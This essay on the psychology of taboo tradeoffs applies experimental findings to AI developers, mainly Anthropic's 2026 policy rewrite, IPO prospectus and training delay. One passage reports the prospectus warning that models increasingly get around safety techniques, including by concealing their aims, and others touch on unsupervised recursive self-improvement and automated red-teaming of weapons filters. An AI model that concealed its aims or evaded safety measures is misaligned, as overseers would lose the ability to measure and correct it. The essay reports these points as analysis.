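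Someone who doesn't have to make a decision can attack whoever does. Fiske and Tetlock had opposition politicians in mind, but rival companies could also do this. If one AI developer published how much revenue it would give up to lower the risk of an accident by 1 percentage point, a competitor with a worse record could accuse it of trading lives for money without ever revealing its own figure.

### The hospital administrator

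Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested these ideas in experiments reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. For the first, they recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups and selected those with consistent views: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine that the researchers expected most people to reject, including votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of outrage, the ordinary purchases averaged 2.68 and the others 4.48. The libertarians weren't much bothered by either kind, while the socialists disliked even the ordinary purchases more than any other group did. What counts as taboo therefore depends on the audience, though the libertarian and socialist samples are too small to reveal much about those groups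 in general.

The researchers also asked the students to help campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half were asked before they judged the purchases and half afterward. Liberals' willingness to help averaged 4.35 out of 7 when asked before and 5.68 when asked afterward, and conservatives' averaged 4.48 and 5.46. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. People who have merely thought about a forbidden deal seem to want to prove that they oppose it. The researchers acknowledged a simpler explanation, that reading the list may have made the students think such sales were becoming a real threat.

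In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other things, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the other, Johnny and a six-year-old boy both needed a transplant, but the hospital had only one liver. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly. Others read that he found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. After learning what he chose, participants rated their outrage on a seven-point scale. The table shows the averages.

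| Robert's choice | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or $1 million for the hospital | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life or another child's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought worse of Robert for taking a long time to decide when the alternative to saving Johnny was keeping money, but better of him when it was saving another child. They were most outraged (5.71) when he thought for a long time and kept the money, and least outraged (1.51) when he quickly chose to save Johnny. When he saved Johnny after long thought, he made the choice nearly everyone wanted, but the outrage was still about 3.4, more than twice as high as when he made it quickly.

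An administrator who cares about his reputation should therefore decide such cases quickly, or at least say that he did. But a hospital that never thinks hard about money will treat fewer patients. Similarly, an AI company that spent three months debating whether a delay was worth $500 million, and then delayed, might look worse than one that never added up the cost.

### Describing the same choice differently

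The hospital's new equipment and doctors might also have saved lives, but the story didn't mention this. If it had said that the $1 million would save three other children, participants would have read about a tragic tradeoff, though Robert's options would have been the same. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often stop objecting to a taboo tradeoff when someone redescribes it as tragic or routine. Robert could mention the three other children, or he could call the decision ordinary budget management. The first description might be more accurate than the original story, while the second would also be true but would leave out the boy.

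Organizations can also explain commercial conduct by its benefit to a community. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012) tested this method in a series of studies in *From the Commercial to the Communal*. In one, students read that Catholic churches in the United States had too few priests to say all the Masses people requested, so the churches were sending some requests to priests in India and sharing the donations with them. Students who got no explanation rated their distress at 4.00 out of 7. An explanation about supply and demand "in the market for prayer services" made little difference, at 3.78. Distress fell to 2.81 among students told that everyone belongs to God's community and it doesn't matter who says the Mass.

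In another study, the communal explanation worked even better on distracted people. Its advantage over the commercial explanation was 0.6 points when students had to remember an easy number while reading, and 1.5 points when the number was hard.

Three more studies were about a company that had lost money developing one product and wanted to recover the money by raising the price of another. The company gave either a commercial reason (profits) or a communal one (research that would benefit everyone). The table shows average distress out of 7, and each pair of rows comes from one study.

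| Product and audience | Commercial reason | Communal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.56 | 4.61 |
| Software | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| Cholesterol drug | 4.53 | 3.47 |
| Wrinkle drug | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Medicine, ordinary readers | 5.86 | 4.97 |
| Medicine, readers primed to think about persuasion | 5.21 | 5.29 |

Communal language helped only when people thought the company owed something to the community. Asked separately, 85 percent of students wanted a drug company to plan its business around communal principles, but only 20 percent wanted this of a software company. Communal language also failed with readers who had just spent a few minutes planning how to persuade a busy friend to do them a favor. Those readers were a little less upset by the commercial reason than other readers were, perhaps because they gave the company credit for honesty. That study had only 158 participants in four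 groups, so this small difference could be due to chance.

Within each study, the price rise was the same whichever reason the company gave. Both reasons could be true, because the extra revenue could pay for research and reward investors. A company can therefore make people feel better about a decision without lying, by mentioning only one use of the money.

### Mock jurors and the cost of a safer car

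In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Six people had suffered severe burns when a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind. The plaintiffs had a company memo that valued the lives lost in such fires at about $2.20 per new car, while moving the fuel tank to a safer place would have cost $8.59. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) quotes a juror who said, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

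The economist Viscusi thinks GM's mistake was valuing a life far too low. The memo used about $200,000, based on what courts awarded to families. Economists at the time put the figure at about $7 million, based on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. At that value, the safer tank was worth $77 per car, and GM should have moved it. Using the higher figure would have led to a safer car, but the juror objected to GM making such a calculation at all.

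Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* surveyed almost 500 jury-eligible people to find out whether jurors would punish a company even if it had analyzed a risk carefully. They read about a carmaker that had decided not to redesign a car's electrical system. The redesign would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. Viscusi's follow-up, *Punitive Damages*, gave two more accounts to 206 other people.

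| How the company decided | Jurors favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It made no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| It valued a life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| It valued a life at $3 million, as the government's car-safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer made an analysis, but the company ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
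| It made an analysis and explained why such analyses are useful | 76% | $1 million |

Analyzing the tradeoff didn't change how often jurors wanted to punish the company, but it made the punishment much larger. The company that followed the regulator's method was punished most heavily. Even an analysis that the company ignored tripled the median award, much as Robert was judged more harshly for hesitating before he saved Johnny.

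Viscusi suspects that jurors try to set a penalty above the company's own figure, so a higher value of life leads to a higher penalty. That could explain the rise from $3.5 million to $10 million, but it explains the rise from $1 million to $3.5 million less well, because everyone, including those whose company made no analysis, had read that the courts awarded the families $800,000. The difference was that in the $3.5 million case, the company had used that figure to decide whether to prevent deaths.

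In the last account, the company said that similar studies had led to stronger doors and better stability controls, and that it had chosen other design changes that "might save more lives at less cost." This explained the purpose of the analysis, but it also presented the choice as one between some lives and others rather than between lives and money. Either difference could have brought the median award back down to $1 million, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

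Jurors may have had good reasons to punish the carmaker. The analysis that used the regulator's figure of $3 million per life valued ten lives at $30 million, less than the $40 million redesign. At the economists' figure of $7 million, the ten lives would have been worth $70 million, and the company should have paid for the redesign. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted Viscusi's finding but doubted that it came from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an accident as predictable after it has happened. Everyone in the experiment had read about the same accident, and only the company's reasoning differed. MacCoun thought the result might instead reflect a clash between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, similarly objected that a book reprinting the study judged punitive damages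 by how well they deter harm and ignored retribution. Someone who believes that knowingly accepting a death is worse than failing to think about it has a consistent reason to punish the company that did the calculation.

MacCoun also warned that simulated cases can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. ExxonMobil partly funded the research in the book, although Feigenson declined to hold that against it.

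### The incentive to write nothing down

Suppose 85 percent of lawsuits end in the median award for their type. Each lawsuit then costs the carmaker an average of $0.85 million in punitive damages if it made no analysis, and $8.5 million if it used the regulator's method. Whatever the jurors' reasons, a company lawyer could conclude that the analysis would have to prevent nine out of ten lawsuits to break even on punitive damages. A company could avoid the extra penalty by improving its cars without writing down how it chose the improvements, but it would then have more trouble finding the best ones.

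Viscusi believes that carmakers responded to earlier verdicts by giving up written analyses of the costs and benefits of safety measures. All the major American companies made such analyses in the 1970s and 1980s. GM recalled millions of cars in 2014 over a faulty ignition switch that had caused at least 13 deaths, and Viscusi found no sign that anyone had compared the cost of a repair with its benefit. GM had told officials to avoid the word "defect", and staff described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done and knew that nobody would do it. Viscusi infers that the verdicts caused this silence, but GM may also have had other reasons, such as wanting to avoid recalls.

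He proposes that courts protect companies that analyze risk by the government's methods and use its value for a life, which was $9.1 million in 2015. A company could use such an analysis in its own defense, but plaintiffs couldn't introduce it separately. This would make honest analysis less dangerous for companies, but it would also let them decide when a jury sees the analysis.

An AI developer would have more trouble than a carmaker qualifying for that protection. Carmakers can count past crashes, and regulators have an agreed value for preventing a death. There is no agreed probability that a new model will help someone make a biological weapon, or value for avoiding human extinction. A developer that wrote down its best guesses would have little official support for them if it had to defend them in court.

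### Who would treat AI safety as sacred

Applying this research to AI companies is an inference, because the experiments concerned hospitals, churches, drug makers, software firms and carmakers. None had participants judge an AI developer that weighed safety against capability.

How the public reacts to an admitted tradeoff probably depends on which danger is at stake. Preventing deaths involves a value that most people already treat as sacred, but hardly anyone would object to weighing a chatbot's politeness against convenience. The same company sells both kinds of safety, much as one drug maker could sell both a cholesterol drug and a wrinkle drug.

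Leading AI developers describe their purpose as benefiting humanity, which invites people to expect more of them than of other software firms. McGraw and colleagues cite research in which customers who had a communal relationship with a company became upset when it charged fees for simple requests. A developer that has said it would never trade safety away may likewise face more anger when it later admits to doing so, which could be one reason for the criticism of Anthropic after it withdrew its promise to pause. But people may instead judge an AI company as they would any other software firm, in which case admitting a commercial motive would do it less harm and communal language would do it little good.

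Employees are more divided. The two researchers could both accept a vague mission, but the one worried about disaster may see any exchange of safety for revenue as a betrayal, while the one hoping for cures sees lives at stake on both sides. Employees who believe in the company may be easier to reassure. In a pilot study for the research on outsourced prayer, the communal explanation worked better on people who attended religious services than on those who rarely or never did. But employees see budgets and hear their managers argue, so they have more chances than the public to notice when an explanation leaves something out.

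Investors are the least likely to be shocked, because they deal with a company by market pricing. Prospective Anthropic investors can already read in its prospectus about its directors' duty to balance competing interests. They would probably worry more about what a jury might do after reading an internal memo. Telling investors that the company counts the cost of delay could therefore reassure them but anger the public, who can read the same document.

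Researchers could test these guesses by replacing Robert with the head of an AI company who must decide whether to delay a model. The delay would cost $500 million in one version and postpone a medical treatment in the other. If participants treat AI safety as sacred, they should be angrier at an executive who thinks for a long time about the money, even if the executive chooses the delay. If they treat it as an ordinary value, they should see the long deliberation as good management. Running the study separately with the public, AI company employees and investors would show whether these groups differ as much as they seem to.

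### How AI companies describe their choices

AI companies describe tradeoffs sometimes as routine and sometimes as tragic. When critics objected to OpenAI's shorter safety tests, the company answered that its testing had become more efficient. This made a decision about risk sound like ordinary management. The description would be accurate if the shorter tests caught the same problems, which OpenAI could check by running the old and new tests on the same model. If the old tests found ten serious flaws and the new ones found seven, the company would have saved time partly by accepting more risk.

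Describing a tradeoff as routine is also fair when little is at stake. Nobody's life depended on the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, so Anthropic could call it "the wrong tradeoff" without seeming to have weighed a life against other goals.

When companies admit more serious tradeoffs, they often describe them in ways that the experiments suggest people will forgive. Amodei acknowledged a "real tension" between leading the field and speeding it up, but both sides of that tension concern safety. In his essay, he presented money as something Anthropic had given up, much as Robert gave up money when he chose Johnny. When Altman defended accepting some harm from AI, he pointed to its benefits, not to OpenAI's revenue. These descriptions may be sincere. There are exceptions, such as Amodei's remark on a podcast that safety work makes commercial pressure harder to bear.

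The most important argument that presents the tradeoff as tragic is that if a careful company stopped, a worse one would lead. This sets one danger to the public against another, so a decision to keep building no longer looks like a choice of profit over lives. Amodei made a version of this argument about projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The argument justifies continuing only if stopping would let a more dangerous rival take the lead, and if the company reduces the danger by more than it adds by competing.

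Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the careful company leads and 30 percent if its rival does, and each is equally likely to lead if both continue. The risk is then 25 percent if the careful company continues and 30 percent if it stops, so it should continue. But suppose its presence also makes both companies hurry, which adds 6 percentage points to the risk whoever leads. The risk if it continues is now 31 percent, so stopping is slightly safer. The company would still be right that a worse rival would lead if it stopped, but that would no longer support the decision to continue.

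The description also barely applies to a delay shorter than the company's lead, since by Amodei's own reasoning no rival would overtake it in that time. If the company refuses even that delay, the danger of a worse company taking the lead can't be the whole reason, and concern about lost sales becomes a more likely explanation.

A company can accurately describe a decision as a tragic choice and still be influenced by money. Delaying a model might postpone a cure and also cost the company $500 million. An executive who mentions only the patients leaves out a reason that may have mattered more. A company that says it needs revenue to pay for safety research may also be leaving out other reasons. If $5 of every extra $100 in revenue goes to that research, the explanation accounts for only that $5, and customers would need to know the figure to judge how much of the company's hurry it explains.

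## What happened when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause its work whenever it couldn't make a model safe enough. It said that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would get ahead, which amounts to admitting that safety can conflict with staying competitive. The reactions give some idea of whether people punish a company for such an admission, and the next nine months show how Anthropic behaved without the promise.

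### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release. The company called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

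The promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic broadened it in the second version, in October 2024. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then urge the US government to regulate. The promise therefore already depended on competitors, but the exception was in a footnote and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

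OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it said it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI can use this exception only after such a release, whereas Anthropic could have used its own while a competitor's model was still in development.

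### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including its filters. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

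Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but only for a "highly capable" model, which it defined as one that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. The table compares Anthropic's old and new promises for when its safeguards aren't ready.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a comparable model | Pause | Delay for as long as Anthropic has a significant lead |
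| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| At least one such competitor is careless | Pause, or use the exception | No promise to delay |

One careless competitor is enough to put Anthropic in the last situation, which it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. The company also acknowledged that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If a competitor develops a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to copy it, but not necessarily a delay.

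Anthropic added two kinds of public document to make up for what it had removed. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company itself sets and grades. Anthropic said the goals were not hard commitments, but it hoped publishing them would push staff to do work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities." In saying this, Anthropic directly admitted that safety work competes with other work inside the company.

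The second is a Risk Report, due every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain whether their benefits justify that risk. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would be dangerous anyway, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The report needs an outside reviewer only if it covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information.

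### Changes since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic words this clarification as a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where it hasn't promised to delay, but outsiders still can't tell when it would pause.

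The July version redefines a highly capable model, and this definition determines when the promises to delay apply. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic gives the example of a field that normally improves ninefold in a year and now improves 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one.

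Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress to a third of its normal speed, but AI systems doing research kept it at normal speed. They would have tripled the speed of research without meeting the second test. Anthropic's reason is that progress in such a case might stay steady and never accelerate. This is a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but it means AI could be doing most of the company's research before either promise to delay applies.

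Other revisions affected who can check the company. The Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic now has to share the complete Risk Reports with only 200 employees, although it had promised them to all staff with regular security clearance. It said it needed to protect very sensitive information as the company grew.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused alone, careless developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time, in a remark that Futurism quoted, that the company felt stopping model training "wouldn't actually help anyone."

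Kaplan could be right in some cases. Suppose two companies each sell a model that would give a terrorist group a 10 percent chance of making a weapon, and that having both models would not raise that chance. If one company withdraws its model, the chance stays at 10 percent. It falls to zero only if both do. Each company can then truthfully say that stopping alone would help nobody, even though the two could remove the danger by stopping together.

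But if having both models raises the chance to 15 percent, one company can lower it by a third by stopping alone. A pause by the leading developer also lowers the chance if it gives everyone else less to copy. Kaplan's remark is therefore a claim about how much Anthropic's own models add to the danger, and that amount could change with every model.

Williams and Freund summarize a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to conclude that a model had reached a dangerous level, because that conclusion could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. An announcement two weeks before the rewrite shows how this incentive could influence a decision. The company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. Reaching that threshold would have required a detailed case that the model was safe. Anthropic added that ruling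 this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. A critic could say that Anthropic dropped the threshold just as its models were reaching it. The company could reply that a threshold everyone has a reason to misjudge is a bad one. The timing fits both explanations, although Anthropic published its doubts about the model before it changed the rule.

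Kaplan's remark and the new policy make clear that Anthropic would lose some of its competitive position if it paused, and that the company considers this position valuable for safety as well as for business. Neither shows how much risk the company would accept to avoid a given loss of position. If a careless competitor is close, Anthropic could accept either a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to protect a three-month lead and still follow the policy, as long as it explained its decision in a Risk Report.

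The word "significant" leaves a similar gap when Anthropic is ahead. Suppose it has a six-month lead and needs four months to finish its safeguards. If any lead of more than a month counts as significant, it will wait the full four months. If only a lead of five months or more counts, it can stop waiting soon after the first month. Publishing a number would tell competitors how long they had to catch up, but the company could have given it to its outside reviewers.

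### Praise, anger and doubt

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but came to see it more positively. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would make it lose its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They preferred the third option, writing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow.

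They approved partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also saw losses. Breaking the old promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a pause would have been a credible warning. A report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and justifies going ahead anyway would get much less attention. They thought Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, which would have limited the tradeoff inside the company whatever its competitors did.

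Futurism was harsher, suggesting that Anthropic might be following OpenAI in abandoning its founding principles. It presented Kaplan's candid explanation as evidence that executives had come to see the promise as a burden.

Others felt deceived. According to Williams and Freund, many people had believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic had failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus passing the Sirens. He accepted Anthropic's responsibility for this, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted a board member using the same image to explain why the company wanted more flexibility.

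One objection to Karnofsky's defense is that a promise is worth little if whoever made it can change it. But a revisable promise can still have some force if changing it is slow. Karnofsky wrote that he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. A company that needs a year to withdraw a promise may have to keep it when a decision comes up next month, so the old policy might have forced a pause if a model had unexpectedly crossed a threshold. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before its hardest test. It said in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen.

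The withdrawal also made Anthropic's later statements harder to believe. In June the company wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This followed from its own argument, because a pause by every developer would avoid the problem Kaplan described. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think Anthropic's statement was "a genuine call to slow down."

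### The November statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and a broad group of signers published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges." It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organizers cited the February decision among their reasons.

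The signers include people who disagree about much else, such as Soares, who fears human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster progress. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Investors seemed less troubled, as Anthropic raised a record $81 billion-plus in its initial public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

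Amodei published his essay on pacing 12 days after the statement. He wrote that faster progress had made "the central tradeoffs more acute" but that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He also made a new promise that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop." This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's reasoning, since careless competitors would presumably still be building AI. Amodei may think a company shouldn't build something it believes will cause a disaster, even if others will build it. If so, there is some level of risk at which Anthropic would give up its position, but he didn't say what level.

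### A delay without a promise

The essay also announced a delay. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) reported that Anthropic had pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

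Accounts of the delay differ. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that postpones only the release can keep training the model and using it internally, while postponing training also means giving up progress.

In November, Anthropic therefore did something like what it had once promised, even though it had withdrawn the promise. This is evidence against the fear that it would never slow down without one. But the old policy called for a pause until the safeguards were good enough, however long that took, and six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice. Anthropic also chose the length and will judge whether the improvements are sufficient. Amodei proposed that every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model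 to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

The new documents may have had some effect too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed a goal due in January 2027, which was to build an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters. The system was meant to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to do the same work. In February the company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so the goal was not trivial. But Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, and it might have built the system anyway, since its filters needed testing.

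Candor about the tradeoff explains at most part of the November delay. By then OpenAI had slowed its own work, rival chief executives had endorsed a slower pace, and protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's offices. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't.

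Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do serious damage. But rumors that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have moved the price.

### Candor, decision or reversal

People could have objected to Anthropic's honesty about the tradeoff, to its decision not to pause alone, or to its reversal of a promise. All three came in one announcement, so the reactions to it don't fully show which of them people objected to, but earlier and later criticism helps.

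There is little sign that critics objected to Anthropic's honesty itself. Williams and Freund counted it in the company's favor, and the complaint in the November statement was that the company had been too little open. "Quietly" doesn't describe February well, since Anthropic announced the new policy and Kaplan explained it to a magazine. The word better fits some smaller changes, such as one in March 2025, when the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new danger level ahead of time and recorded this in the policy's list of changes. The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared two months later, so Anthropic had drawn this kind of criticism before it was candid about the tradeoff.

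The decision mattered to some critics. Williams and Freund worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they would have the same worry about a company that had never promised anything. The signers in November objected above all to the race toward self-improving AI, which Anthropic could have joined under either policy.

Anthropic's reversal best explains the loss of trust. The experiments on hospitals and carmakers don't settle this, because none of the decision-makers in them had first promised never to make the tradeoff. Comparing Anthropic with Google DeepMind would be a useful check. In January DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had also favored a pause only if every competitor joined, but he had no promise like Anthropic's to withdraw. If critics were much easier on him than on Anthropic, the broken promise would be the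 likely reason.

Williams and Freund feared that some other developers would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing anything like its Risk Reports. A developer that had promised only to take safety seriously could have made the same decision as Anthropic in February without announcing it, and critics could not have pointed to a broken promise.

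## What companies disclose and what they leave out

Even if a company has promised nothing, US law lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue if the prospectus contains a serious falsehood or leaves out something important. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be careful in its prospectus than in an essay or a sales pitch. By the time it filed, it had also described its safety work to customers, researchers and the public, and each audience heard a somewhat different account.

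### Warnings to investors

Anthropic published a preliminary prospectus on October 26, 2026. It could amend the document until November 18, when its registration took effect and it priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). About 30 percent of the preliminary version's 240,000 words concern risks, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

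ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Anthropic wrote that people inside the company had raised this concern. It added that its safeguards were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented."

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result." Much of the evidence that newer models are both more capable and better behaved comes from alignment tests. If those tests become less reliable as models get stronger, a company could keep reporting progress on both capability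 and behavior after behavior had stopped improving.

These warnings don't oblige Anthropic to do anything. A company can warn that its product might end civilization and still release the next version. The warnings also protect it, because an investor who has read about a danger will struggle to argue in court that the company hid it. But The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued that the legal setting makes the warnings more believable. It said that talking about extinction had carried little risk for Anthropic and had helped to distinguish its brand, whereas a prospectus exposes a company to lawsuits. That is a good reason to think Anthropic's managers consider the danger real, though it doesn't show what they would give up to reduce it.

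Chakravorti objected that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and nothing about workers losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" on harm to outsiders. Chakravorti runs a register of such harms, so he has a stake in the idea, but he is right that the prospectus is for investors. Securities law protects people who bought shares, so someone injured in an attack that Claude assisted would have to sue on other grounds.

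Anthropic's duty to balance profit against public benefit doesn't make up for missing disclosures. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. The article also notes that Google's 2004 prospectus included the phrase "Don't Be Evil," which was not legally binding.

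### One company, several audiences

Investors had asked about the tradeoff before the filing appeared. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to look for information on safety incidents, testing, and whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earned from its best models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the filing downplayed both the danger and Anthropic's "willingness to pay real costs for safety." In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Five weeks later, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. If Mowshowitz is right, the company emphasized its sacrifices more to the public than to the investors who would pay for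 them.

The filing does describe one expensive refusal. Anthropic would not let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan writes that President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended, and that customers might delay purchases or decide against them. Investors can learn from this that the company will sometimes lose business over a principle. But the filing lists the dispute as a risk, alongside hazards that Anthropic didn't choose, so readers can easily miss that the company made a tradeoff.

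Customers hear more about where safety and commercial interests overlap. Amodei told Kahn in 2025 about "synergies" between safety and what businesses want, and some of those businesses picked Claude because they considered it more secure. That doesn't contradict the warning that people have circumvented Anthropic's safeguards, since a product can be safer than its competitors and still fail. But a bank that read only the sales material would learn about the security advantage and not the failures.

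The accounts differ most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer told other researchers that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The two statements are consistent because the first rules out only self-improvement without human oversight. But a reader needs both to see that Anthropic is under commercial pressure to take the step it considers especially dangerous.

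The prospectus was also a poor guide to what Anthropic would do next. Mowshowitz read it to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. Twelve days after the registration took effect, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### A figure for safety research

US accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research and development, but they don't require an AI developer to separate safety research from the rest. The figures Mowshowitz draws from the filing, such as $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, cover the whole company.

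Anthropic gave a figure for safety in a separate publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, on September 17. It covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20. Research led by AI systems used about 12 percent.

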